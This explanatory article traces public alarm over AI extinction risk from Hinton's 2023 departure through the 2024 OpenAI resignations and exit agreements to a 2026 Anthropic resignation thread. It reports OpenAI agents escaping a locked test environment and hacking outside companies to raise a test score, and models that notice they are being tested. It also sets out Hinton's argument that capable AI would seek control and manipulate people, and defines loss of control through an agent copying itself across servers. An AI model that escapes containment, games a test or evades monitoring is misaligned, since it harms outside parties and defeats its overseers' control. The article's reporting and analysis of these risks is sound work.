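# Public alarm over AI extinction risk, from the 2024 resignations to 2026: how it spread and how experts received the claims

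## The extinction claim and the two waves of alarm

Researchers had argued for years about the claim that artificial intelligence could kill every human being before most people heard of it. The claim made headlines in 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible, left Google to speak about the dangers. It has returned to the news twice since then, each time after a resignation.

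The first wave ran through May and June 2024. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, resigned and accused the company in a thread on X of putting products ahead of safety. Within three weeks, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter. The second wave built up during 2026 and broke in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from OpenAI's rival Anthropic and posted his own thread. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Lichtenberg reported in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) that Coxon's thread had over 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's.

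### What the words mean

Extinction means the death of every human being, so even a catastrophe worse than any in history could fall short of it. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculates that a disease lethal to 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive.

The wider term "existential catastrophe" covers both extinction and a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, for example a world where people are fed and housed but live under AI systems that nobody can ever again overrule. The literature review *Extinction of the human species* uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition, which includes the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential as well as extinction. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher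 Hilary Greaves considers a simpler definition, human extinction alone, and finds at least two problems with it.

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or shut down AI systems that act against their wishes. One example would be an AI agent that had copied itself onto thousands of servers and replaced the copies faster than engineers could delete them. Official definitions differ in how hard recovery has to be. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares two of them. The European Union's code of practice for AI models defines it as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and leaves open whether they might regain it. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment with advisers from over 30 countries, requires that there be no clear path to regaining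 control. The 2026 edition requires that regaining it be extremely costly or impossible. According to a footnote in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), even cases where regaining control is impossible need not end in extinction, and range from dystopias to the complete marginalisation of humanity.

Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of failure. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Training had rewarded going to that spot as much as collecting the coin, and the agent had learned to go to the spot.

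Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, but a system that also outdid the best virologists and generals might. One feared route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors, which do the same in turn. For example, a model might design its replacement in a year, and the replacement might design the next one in a month. This matters for interpreting Hubinger's number because, TechSpot reported, he considers the risk from current models low and is worried about superintelligence arising from this loop.

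In September 2026, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, wrote that if developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects people to lose control of it permanently, and that then "most people could die". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quoted him in a story about human extinction, but Christiano was making a conditional prediction of existential catastrophe. He described mass death as a possible consequence and did not say that everyone would die.

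A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI causes a catastrophe, but both the event and the period vary by speaker. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", he was stating a p(doom), not a 25% chance of extinction.

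Hinton and Hubinger gave probabilities of extinction over different time horizons. Hinton has put the chance at 10–20% within three decades, a figure that opens The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, while Hubinger put it at "more than 10%" within one decade. If the danger were the same every year, Hinton's range would come to roughly 3–7% for any one decade, well under Hubinger's figure. That assumption is crude, since most of the worry is about systems that do not exist yet. The word "decade" is also ambiguous. Coxon wrote about what AI could do by the end of the decade, so around 2030, while Hubinger's next decade runs to 2036. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) used "this decade" for both men's claims.

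A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples, and SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) adds Meta and younger firms such as Thinking Machines.

Two more terms come from outside AI. A superforecaster is a person with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, such as someone who beats nearly all other entrants year after year at predicting elections. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, which introduces the results of a 2022 forecasting tournament, describes that record as accuracy "over short time horizons". A superforecaster's opinion about 2100 is therefore an extrapolation from a different kind of question. In an availability cascade, a concept from the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, a claim seems more plausible because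 people repeat it more often. Someone who sees the 10% figure in forty posts over a week may come to find it credible, even though all forty trace back to Hubinger. Lichtenberg adds that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one.

### Three claims that travel together

Hubinger's reply to Coxon began "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and then gave his own estimate of the probability. In two sentences he made three claims: that AI could cause extinction, that it has a particular chance of doing so within ten years, and that people inside the labs believe in the danger. These claims need different evidence, but most of the coverage treated them as one.

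The weakest of these claims is that AI could in principle cause extinction, because establishing it takes only one path that nobody can rule out. Vermeer's team at RAND started from the hypothesis that no scenario can be described in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They looked only at whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not at whether it would try. They concluded that it would be very hard, but Vermeer says "it is not absurd to say it could". Hinton said much the same in March 2023, when CBS News asked him about the chances of AI wiping out humanity. Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers* quotes his answer: "It's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say". Many people who think the danger is remote could agree with either man.

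The claim that there is a one in ten chance of extinction by 2036 needs much more support than the claim that extinction is "not absurd". For it to happen by then, somebody has to build the dangerous system, the system has to go wrong in the relevant way, and people have to fail to stop it. There are no past cases from which to estimate the odds. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) noted that Hubinger gave a personal estimate rather than a company forecast, that subjective probabilities of unprecedented events are not measurements, and that many serious researchers put the figure far lower. Vermeer, who accepts that extinction is possible, doubted that such estimates are useful for making policy.

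The claim that people inside the labs believe this can be checked by asking them. Coxon made it about his former colleagues. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, made it about AI developers in general and added that more senior staff are more concerned. The claim could be true even if AI is harmless, since sincere people are often mistaken. The most common objection to the alarm is that Anthropic and OpenAI talk up the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that suits them. That objection only challenges whether the staff are sincere. Even if every employee of both companies were insincere, that would not be evidence about whether a designed pathogen could reach the last isolated village.

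Lab staff's belief in the danger is some evidence for it. Axios argued that they see models the public has not seen, and that it would be reckless to ignore them. That argument seems right for claims about what the newest models can do, but it is much weaker for claims about a superintelligence, which the staff have not seen either.

### Hinton's departure and the one-sentence statement

Hinton announced on 1 May 2023 that he had left Google. He was 75 and had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without weighing the effect on Google, which he said had "acted very responsibly". DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reports that he used to think AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years off, but no longer did.

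Much of what Hinton warned about that week was more immediate, such as fake images and text and lost jobs. He made the argument about extinction more fully at a conference two days after his New York Times interview appeared. Brown describes the conference in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Hinton argued, roughly, that sooner or later someone will give AI systems the ability to set their own subgoals. Gaining more control helps with almost any goal, so a capable system will tend to adopt it as a subgoal. A system much smarter than people, and trained on everything they have written about manipulation, would not need to act directly, because it could get people to act for it. Hinton thought it conceivable that humanity is "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence".

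Hinton gave no percentage in either of these accounts. Lichtenberg, writing three years later, links the 10–20% estimate to Hinton's 2023 departure, but in reports from that spring Hinton said only that extinction was not inconceivable, so the estimate is better treated as a later one.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a Californian non-profit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, and the heads of the three leading labs: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Amodei.

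Those last three names made the statement newsworthy. In March more than 27,000 people, including Elon Musk, had signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, but Time observed that the leaders of the AI companies had not. The new statement proposed no pause or other measure. It also gave no probability, date or account of how the deaths would happen, so people could sign it whether they put the risk at one in a thousand or one in two. The organisers said its purpose was to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts took the most severe risks seriously. Nobody from Meta signed, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had already dismissed such warnings.

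The statement dates from 2023, a year before the first wave of resignations. Leike was still at OpenAI then, and the company's chief executive was among the signatories. Writers sometimes get the year wrong. Vermeer, for example, writes in Scientific American that hundreds of researchers signed it in 2024.

### The two waves by date

- **17 May 2024.** Leike posted his thread, a couple of days after Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, announced that he too was leaving. The company dissolved the "Superalignment" team the two had led. Sutskever's farewell was no warning at all: he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AI "that is both safe and beneficial", according to Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*.
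- **4 June 2024.** Seven named and six anonymous signatories, most of them from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They listed loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction" among several risks and asked for protection for employees who speak up.
- **9 February 2026.** Mrinank Sharma, head of safeguards research at Anthropic, left with a letter that said "the world is in peril". He meant a whole series of interconnected crises, of which AI was one, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk* makes clear.
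- **21 July 2026.** OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The account is in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).
- **28 July 2026.** Employees of the frontier labs published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. SiliconANGLE counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, Amodei among them. There were more than 1,200 a day later, by the count of Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.
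- **8 September 2026.** Coxon posted his resignation thread, and Hubinger and Marks backed him. Outlets disagree slightly about the day. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, has Coxon posting on Monday the 7th where most have Tuesday, and Hubinger's reply carries the date of the 8th or the 9th depending on who reprints it.

The 2023 statement called extinction a risk worth the world's attention. In 2024, Leike complained that OpenAI had let safety slide, and the open letter said loss of control might lead to extinction. Well-known figures were already stating probabilities by then, but the letter includes no probability or date.

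Hubinger gave the extinction estimate of "more than 10% within the next decade" in September 2026. That was also when senior safety staff who were still in their jobs vouched for a departing colleague's account of what people at the labs believe. Attaching the estimate to the 2024 resignations changes what it predicts, because a decade that starts in May 2024 ends in May 2034, more than two years before Hubinger's does.

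## The 2024 resignations at OpenAI and the open letter

OpenAI's leaders and its safety researchers had been at odds for at least six months when Leike resigned. In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid". Sutskever, a board member, voted for the firing and told Altman the news. The staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part. A law firm later investigated and, according to The Decoder, cleared Altman.

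Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving. In his farewell, which Fortune (2024) quoted, he called the company's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and endorsed Altman and the other leaders. He also hinted at a personal project, which turned out to be his own startup, Safe Superintelligence. His praise for Altman, whom he had voted to fire, is hard to interpret. Under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, people who criticised the company after leaving could lose their shares, so a friendly farewell from that month is poor evidence of what its writer thought.

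### Leike's thread

Leike opened his thread of 17 May by saying that the previous day had been his last as head of alignment, joint leader of the Superalignment team and an executive at OpenAI. He praised his colleagues and their research. He wrote that leaving was one of the hardest things he had ever done, because people urgently need to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than themselves.

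Jan Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, and that the disagreement had reached a breaking point. He wanted "much more of our bandwidth" to go into preparing for the next generations of models, through work on security, monitoring, preparedness, safety, adversarial robustness (making a model behave well even when someone is trying to trick it), alignment, confidentiality and societal impact. Most of these priorities would make sense even to someone who thought superintelligence was a fantasy. Leike added that these problems are hard and that he was "concerned we aren't on a trajectory to get there".

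He next complained about access to computing power. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" over the previous few months and had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed for its research, but he gave no figures.

Leike's most quoted lines came near the end. "Building smarter-than-human machines is an inherently dangerous endeavor," he wrote, and OpenAI was taking on an enormous responsibility for all of humanity. But "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He was describing "the past years" and did not name a product, a skipped test or a decision that he thought was wrong, but "shiny products" was easy to read as a dig at GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation, which OpenAI had shown off four days earlier.

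He ended with a message to the colleagues he was leaving, saying that OpenAI had to become a company that put safety first. He urged them to "learn to feel the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as a person in every area) and said he believed they could "ship" the change in culture that was needed.

Leike did not mention extinction in the thread, and he gave no probability or date for a disaster. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the post that had launched his team ten months earlier, was more alarming. In it, Leike and Sutskever wrote that superintelligence might arrive within the decade and "could lead to the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction."

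### The promise of 20%

The line about compute was so damaging because of what OpenAI had promised in that announcement. It gave the new team four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI roughly as good at the work as a human, and then run it on vast amounts of compute. To get there, the team would train the system with the help of other AI systems that could judge work too difficult for people to check, then search its behaviour and inner workings for signs of trouble. Finally, the team would deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them. Nearly all of this requires large models and many chips.

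To support this work, OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The wording allows for much less than a fifth of the company's computing, because "to date" ties the promise to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, the promise on one reading comes to 20 units over four years, or an average of 5 a year. Those 5 would be 1% of the company's computing if it was using 500 units a year by 2026. The compute was also for the problem of superintelligence alignment, to which OpenAI expected "many teams to contribute", so the Superalignment team could not necessarily claim all of it.

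The team did not know what the promise meant either. A source in Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, says nobody told the researchers whether they would get 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1–2% for three years and most of it in the fourth.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never got close to 20% by any measure. It received a much smaller share through the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra, or "flex", compute between budgets, but managers routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. The team still published some work, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but the compute shortage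 delayed its more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. Five of them backed Leike's account and said it got worse after the failed attempt to remove Altman. Sutskever, the only person on the team with enough political capital to win arguments over compute, took no part in directing it after that. One source said the team had been short of compute from the start. If that is right, the shortage was not simply a punishment for being on the losing side of the boardroom dispute.

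All of these people were anonymous, and they were describing a team that had just lost its leaders and been dissolved. Kahn does not say how much compute the team received, and OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. The company technically still had more than three years to deliver, but it had dissolved what it called its "chief basic research bet" after ten months. The reporting is good evidence that OpenAI fell far short in those ten months, but it does not show by how much.

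OpenAI told the roughly 25 people left on the team that it was reassigning them. According to Quartz, the company said other research groups would absorb their work. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over Leike's responsibilities but kept them for less than three months. By early August he had joined Anthropic, where Leike already worked (Fortune, 2024). Later that month Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April, said in Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at the company remained.

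### What OpenAI said in reply

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike on X the next day. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reprints the whole statement. They thanked him and said OpenAI had raised awareness of the risks and called for international governance "before such calls were popular". They also said it had laid the foundations for releasing capable systems safely, and gave GPT-4 as an example. They expected the future to be harder than the past, so safety work would have to keep up with each new model. They wrote that they were not sure when they would reach their "safety bar for releases", and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines".

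They did not mention compute or the 20%, or address Leike's claim that he and the leadership had long fought over priorities. The statement does show where they differed from him on method. They wrote that there was "no proven playbook" and that "empirical understanding" should guide the way. Kahn took this to mean much more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on how to make later, stronger ones safe.

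That approach is defensible, since researchers can run experiments on systems that exist. But OpenAI had set up the Superalignment team because it believed its existing methods "will not scale to superintelligence", as people would no longer be able to judge whether a much smarter system had done its work properly. Careful testing of GPT-4's successors addresses that worry only if the lessons carry over to systems that people cannot check.

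Ten days later the company announced a Safety and Security Committee led by Altman. Its job was to make recommendations on critical safety and security decisions across OpenAI's projects, whereas the Superalignment team had done research. Fortune (2024) was therefore not quite right to call it a new team "with the same charge" as the one Altman had dismantled. Altman's role was also an obvious problem, because the committee would advise on whether his own company's decisions were safe. He left the committee that September.

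Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reported the views of people who thought the whole dispute misguided. Some doubted that ever larger models would lead to AGI. Others had long argued that doomsday scenarios flatter AI researchers and distract from concrete harms such as discrimination, scams and lost jobs. Axios wrote that the departures were at least as likely to be "the last gasp of dissent" over OpenAI's strategy of speed as a sign of a larger divide. The open letter undercut that view when it appeared two weeks later.

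### The exit agreements

On the day of Leike's thread, the news site Vox published a story that did OpenAI more immediate harm. Its reporter, Kelsey Piper, had seen the agreement OpenAI gave departing employees. Willison, a programmer with a widely read blog, reproduces the main passage. The agreement barred people who signed from ever criticising OpenAI or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose all their vested equity.

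Vested equity is the shares an employee has already earned by staying long enough. At OpenAI it was often most of a person's pay and could be worth millions of dollars. Technology companies commonly ask departing employees to keep secrets, but IT Brew (2024) pointed out that threatening to take back pay they had already earned was unusual. It was also unclear how much of the agreement a court would have enforced. The US labour regulator had sharply restricted such clauses in severance agreements the year before, but its ruling did not cover supervisors, who would presumably include someone like Leike.

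Altman apologised on 18 May. He said that he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that he was "genuinely embarrassed". Four days later, Vox published leaked company documents that made his claim not to have known hard to accept. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* summarised the documents as showing that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers that put former employees' equity at risk. Altman's signature was on the April 2023 incorporation documents of the company that held the staff's shares, and those documents included the power to cancel vested equity.

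The leaked papers also show that OpenAI gave some departing employees seven days to sign a long and complicated agreement. When one held out and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his shares and told him he would be excluded from future share sales. OpenAI was a private company, so employees could sell only when it arranged a sale. Someone excluded from every sale would own shares worth millions on paper but might never be able to sell them. Altman could therefore truthfully say that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's equity, even though employees had good reason to fear losing the value of theirs.

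Altman's signature shows that he could have known about the clause, but he may not have read what he signed. In an April 2025 court declaration reported by Fortune (2025), Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher then working at its rival Anthropic, called Altman "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the exit agreements and how far he was involved. The declaration accompanied a brief by twelve former employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused Altman and OpenAI of betraying the company's nonprofit mission. A federal jury sided with Altman in May 2026, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict did not settle who knew what about the exit agreements.

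OpenAI backed down within a week of the first story. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) describes a staff meeting on 22 May at which Altman and two other executives took questions about the agreements. The next day the company wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most former staff from it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the release excluded agreements in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee.

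It is harder to say how many people kept quiet because of these terms. In *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online thread where former employees described what they had signed, one recalled signing the agreement and assuming that nobody could mean it literally. It had never occurred to this person that OpenAI could take back the shares. But Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity because they feared losing their jobs, their equity or both.

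### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

The agreements became public largely because Kokotajlo would not sign one. He had joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on AI governance, the study of how companies and states should manage the technology. He told Vox that he had hoped the company would behave more responsibly as it got closer to AGI, but had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI".

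Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to give up his OpenAI equity to remain free to criticise the company. TIME put the equity at about $2 million, and The Decoder reported that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. In the end he did not have to give it up, although several accounts, including The Decoder's, say that he did. He confirmed in May 2024 that he still had his vested equity, according to the encyclopedia entry *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*.

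Kokotajlo had every reason to think the money was gone when he refused, so it is very hard to argue that he was insincere or seeking publicity for the company. But his sacrifice does not show what he saw at OpenAI. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, so he could say that he had lost trust but not give all his reasons. In press interviews that June, he estimated a 70% chance of catastrophe, and he later became better known for a detailed scenario of how AI might take over.

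### The "Right to Warn" letter

Kokotajlo was one of thirteen people who signed the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, dated 4 June 2024. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees. The other two were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had earlier worked at Anthropic. The letter was about the fear of retaliation, and the four signatories still at OpenAI stayed anonymous. Nanda was the only person to sign by name while employed at a frontier lab. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who wrote a standard textbook on AI, endorsed the letter.

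The letter mentions extinction early on, as the last in a list of risks that also includes deeper inequality, manipulation, misinformation and loss of control. The signatories offered no evidence of their own that AI could cause extinction, but cited AI companies, governments and other experts who had already acknowledged such risks. The rest of the letter is about employees' freedom to raise concerns.

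The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work, but have only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public. They added that the companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments oversee the companies properly, they argued, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stop those employees from talking. Ordinary whistleblower law does not help much because it mainly protects people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

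They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. No agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risk, and no retaliation against critics through their vested pay.
2. A way for staff to raise concerns anonymously with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. A culture in which current and former employees can raise such concerns openly, including in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
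4. No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had in effect granted much of the first demand twelve days earlier, when it released most former staff from the ban on criticism. The fourth demand was the radical one, since few companies would promise in advance to tolerate leaks. The signatories agreed that staff should first use a proper anonymous process once one existed, but wanted them to be free to go public until then. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline, and pointed to its new safety committee.

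Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the group called the company reckless without offering many details. That is a fair description, but the signatories had a fair answer, since their point was that they were not free to give details. Readers still had to decide whether to trust thirteen people, nearly half of them anonymous, about dangers that the letter described only in general terms.

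### What the insiders could prove

The insiders proved their claims about the exit agreements. Reporters had the signed documents, and OpenAI admitted the policy, apologised and changed it. OpenAI also announced the 20% compute promise to the Superalignment team and later confirmed that the team had ended, so neither is in dispute. The reports that the team's requests for compute were refused come from anonymous sources whose accounts are largely consistent.

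The people who accused OpenAI of putting products ahead of safety were well placed to judge, but none of them published a decision or an internal record that would let an outsider check the claim. None of the 2024 critics produced evidence that AI would cause extinction. A company that silences its staff and denies its safety team resources may be untrustworthy with any technology, even one that could not cause extinction.

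Law professor Peter Salib treated the departures as evidence that OpenAI had abandoned safety in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024). He argued that OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world for a researcher who fears AI to work. It had the best models and the money to study them, and its staff would be among the first to see a truly dangerous system. People who believed in the danger would give that up only if the company had clearly abandoned safety. He also did not think they were clinging to an obsolete field, since Leike and Sutskever could easily have moved to prestigious work on making AI more capable. He answered the suspicion that talk of extinction is marketing by pointing out that cigarette and opioid companies did not advertise that their products were deadly.

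The argument depends on OpenAI being the best place for this work. Leike's move to Anthropic, where he continued alignment research, suggests that he no longer thought so. The move is consistent with his complaint that OpenAI had made the research too difficult, but it also means he gave up much less by leaving than Salib supposed. Sutskever's departure also fits the argument poorly, because he had just said publicly that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AGI. The departures are decent evidence that safety researchers had lost an internal fight at OpenAI, but only weak evidence of how dangerous AI is.

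### From the four demands to the law

In the summer of 2024, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to Altman about the exit agreements and the open letter. They quoted the letter's signatories as having "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". That phrase does not appear in the open letter. It closely matches the reason Kokotajlo had given for quitting, so Warren and Trahan seem to have attributed his words to all the signatories.

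Legislation took longer. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025, but California enacted a law first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Under SB 53, a frontier lab may not use a contract or company policy to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk", and it may not punish them for reporting one. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The law sets its threshold for catastrophe far below extinction, at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. It lists an AI model evading its developer's control as one way such an incident could happen.

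SB 53 gives the signatories part of what they asked for. They had complained that whistleblower law covers only illegal acts, and SB 53 covers dangers that may be legal. It also provides the anonymous channel they wanted, at least inside the biggest companies. But it protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people within the company. It does not protect an engineer on a product team who notices something alarming, or anyone who goes to a newspaper.

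SB 53 would not have protected Leike's thread, because he wrote it for the public and a shortage of compute is not a specific and substantial danger. Kokotajlo would have had slightly more protection as an employee with a safety role. Under the law, a lifelong ban on criticism could not have stopped him from reporting a catastrophic risk to the attorney general, but the law would not have protected his $2 million if he had told Vox that he had lost trust in OpenAI.

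## The September 2026 resignation thread and its supporters

In his thread, Jacob Coxon objected to OpenAI and Anthropic racing each other, fairly openly, towards AI that improves itself. Unlike Leike, he described no broken promise, and he mentioned no refused request for computing power or threatening exit agreement.

Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns by predicting enormous amounts of text. His job was to make models more capable, although ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) introduced him as a former safety researcher. He had done this work for about three years, mostly at OpenAI. He wrote that he had spent them "at both OpenAI and Anthropic", which is easy to misread as three years at each. Some of his critics claimed he had lasted only six weeks at Anthropic, but according to Axios'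 *Scoop*, he said it was four months. The blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) accepts the four months but also says he joined in July, which cannot be right because he resigned on 8 September.

### The thread's claims

Coxon opened by charging that neither company is acting responsibly and that both are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He could see the race from the inside, although it has not yet led to superintelligence. OpenAI was open about its part in it. Fortune (2026) reported the company's own figures, which showed that experiments per researcher had reached their highest level since it began counting in January 2025. Several teams had stopped holding office hours for researchers with problems, because AI agents now handled much of that work. OpenAI added that people still set the research priorities, and that humans had to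 step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

He then predicted that AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources". The only support he gives for this in the thread is that progress has been fast and is not slowing.

In his most quoted claim, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...". He added that many executives and senior researchers choose their words for the press "to sound sensible", but that he had heard them express fear in private. He was in a position to know this, but he named none of the executives, so nobody can check what they told him. The word "could" is also compatible with almost any probability. He also wrote that no other human activity is as dangerous. That is his own judgement, and supporting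 it would require a comparison with nuclear weapons, which he did not make.

Coxon then explained why people who believe this keep building AI. At OpenAI, he wrote, many "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but think nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. This is also testimony, and if many of OpenAI's staff have not taken in the stakes, his claim about what "the people building AI" believe applies to fewer people than it seems to.

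He calls the companies irresponsible on moral grounds. In his view, starting the "endgame" is a gamble that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack" (an office chat program). He argues that trying to solve alignment at top speed would require extraordinary confidence that no better path exists, and he doesn't think anyone has grounds for that confidence. The Next Web pointed out that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it, but never called it fake.

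Coxon was more hopeful about cooperation than most summaries of the thread suggest. He thought that warning shots such as the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had made agreements between American labs more likely. But he did not think the world was on track to prevent a global race, and wrote that preventing one might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

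He ended by asking researchers at the labs whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence "without a rigorous understanding of its mind", and whether they would keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions". He did not ask anyone to resign, though Nolan took the questions as a call to follow his lead.

The day after the thread, he told Axios that models now detect when someone is testing them and reason about it, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". This makes them harder to monitor, and he said that this difficulty and the pressure to win were his breaking point. He also described what sometimes felt to him like "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead.

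### Who backed him

Hubinger's reply quoted only the post about what AI developers believe, so his "Jacob is correct here" applies to that post rather than to the whole thread. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the exchange. After giving his estimate of more than 10%, Hubinger wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and were not clearly on track to have one. His admission that the company had no plan is remarkable because his job is to find one. He did not say that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly, though, and "trying its best" suggests that he disagreed with Coxon about that.

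Samuel Marks, who leads one of Anthropic's oversight teams, said he was writing in a personal capacity. He called the thread "very worth reading" and set out his own view in five points. The first was that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly within a few years. The quoted phrase would also cover someone who fears a permanent loss of control but expects people to survive it. Marks said companies continue developing the technology partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think their rivals are less responsible.

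He also wrote that engineers cannot program an AI to behave well in the way they program ordinary software. They have methods that "nudge" it towards better behaviour but "nothing that can robustly align" it. The plan, insofar as there is one, he wrote, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's systems. He added that many staff at AI companies "desperately want to slow down".

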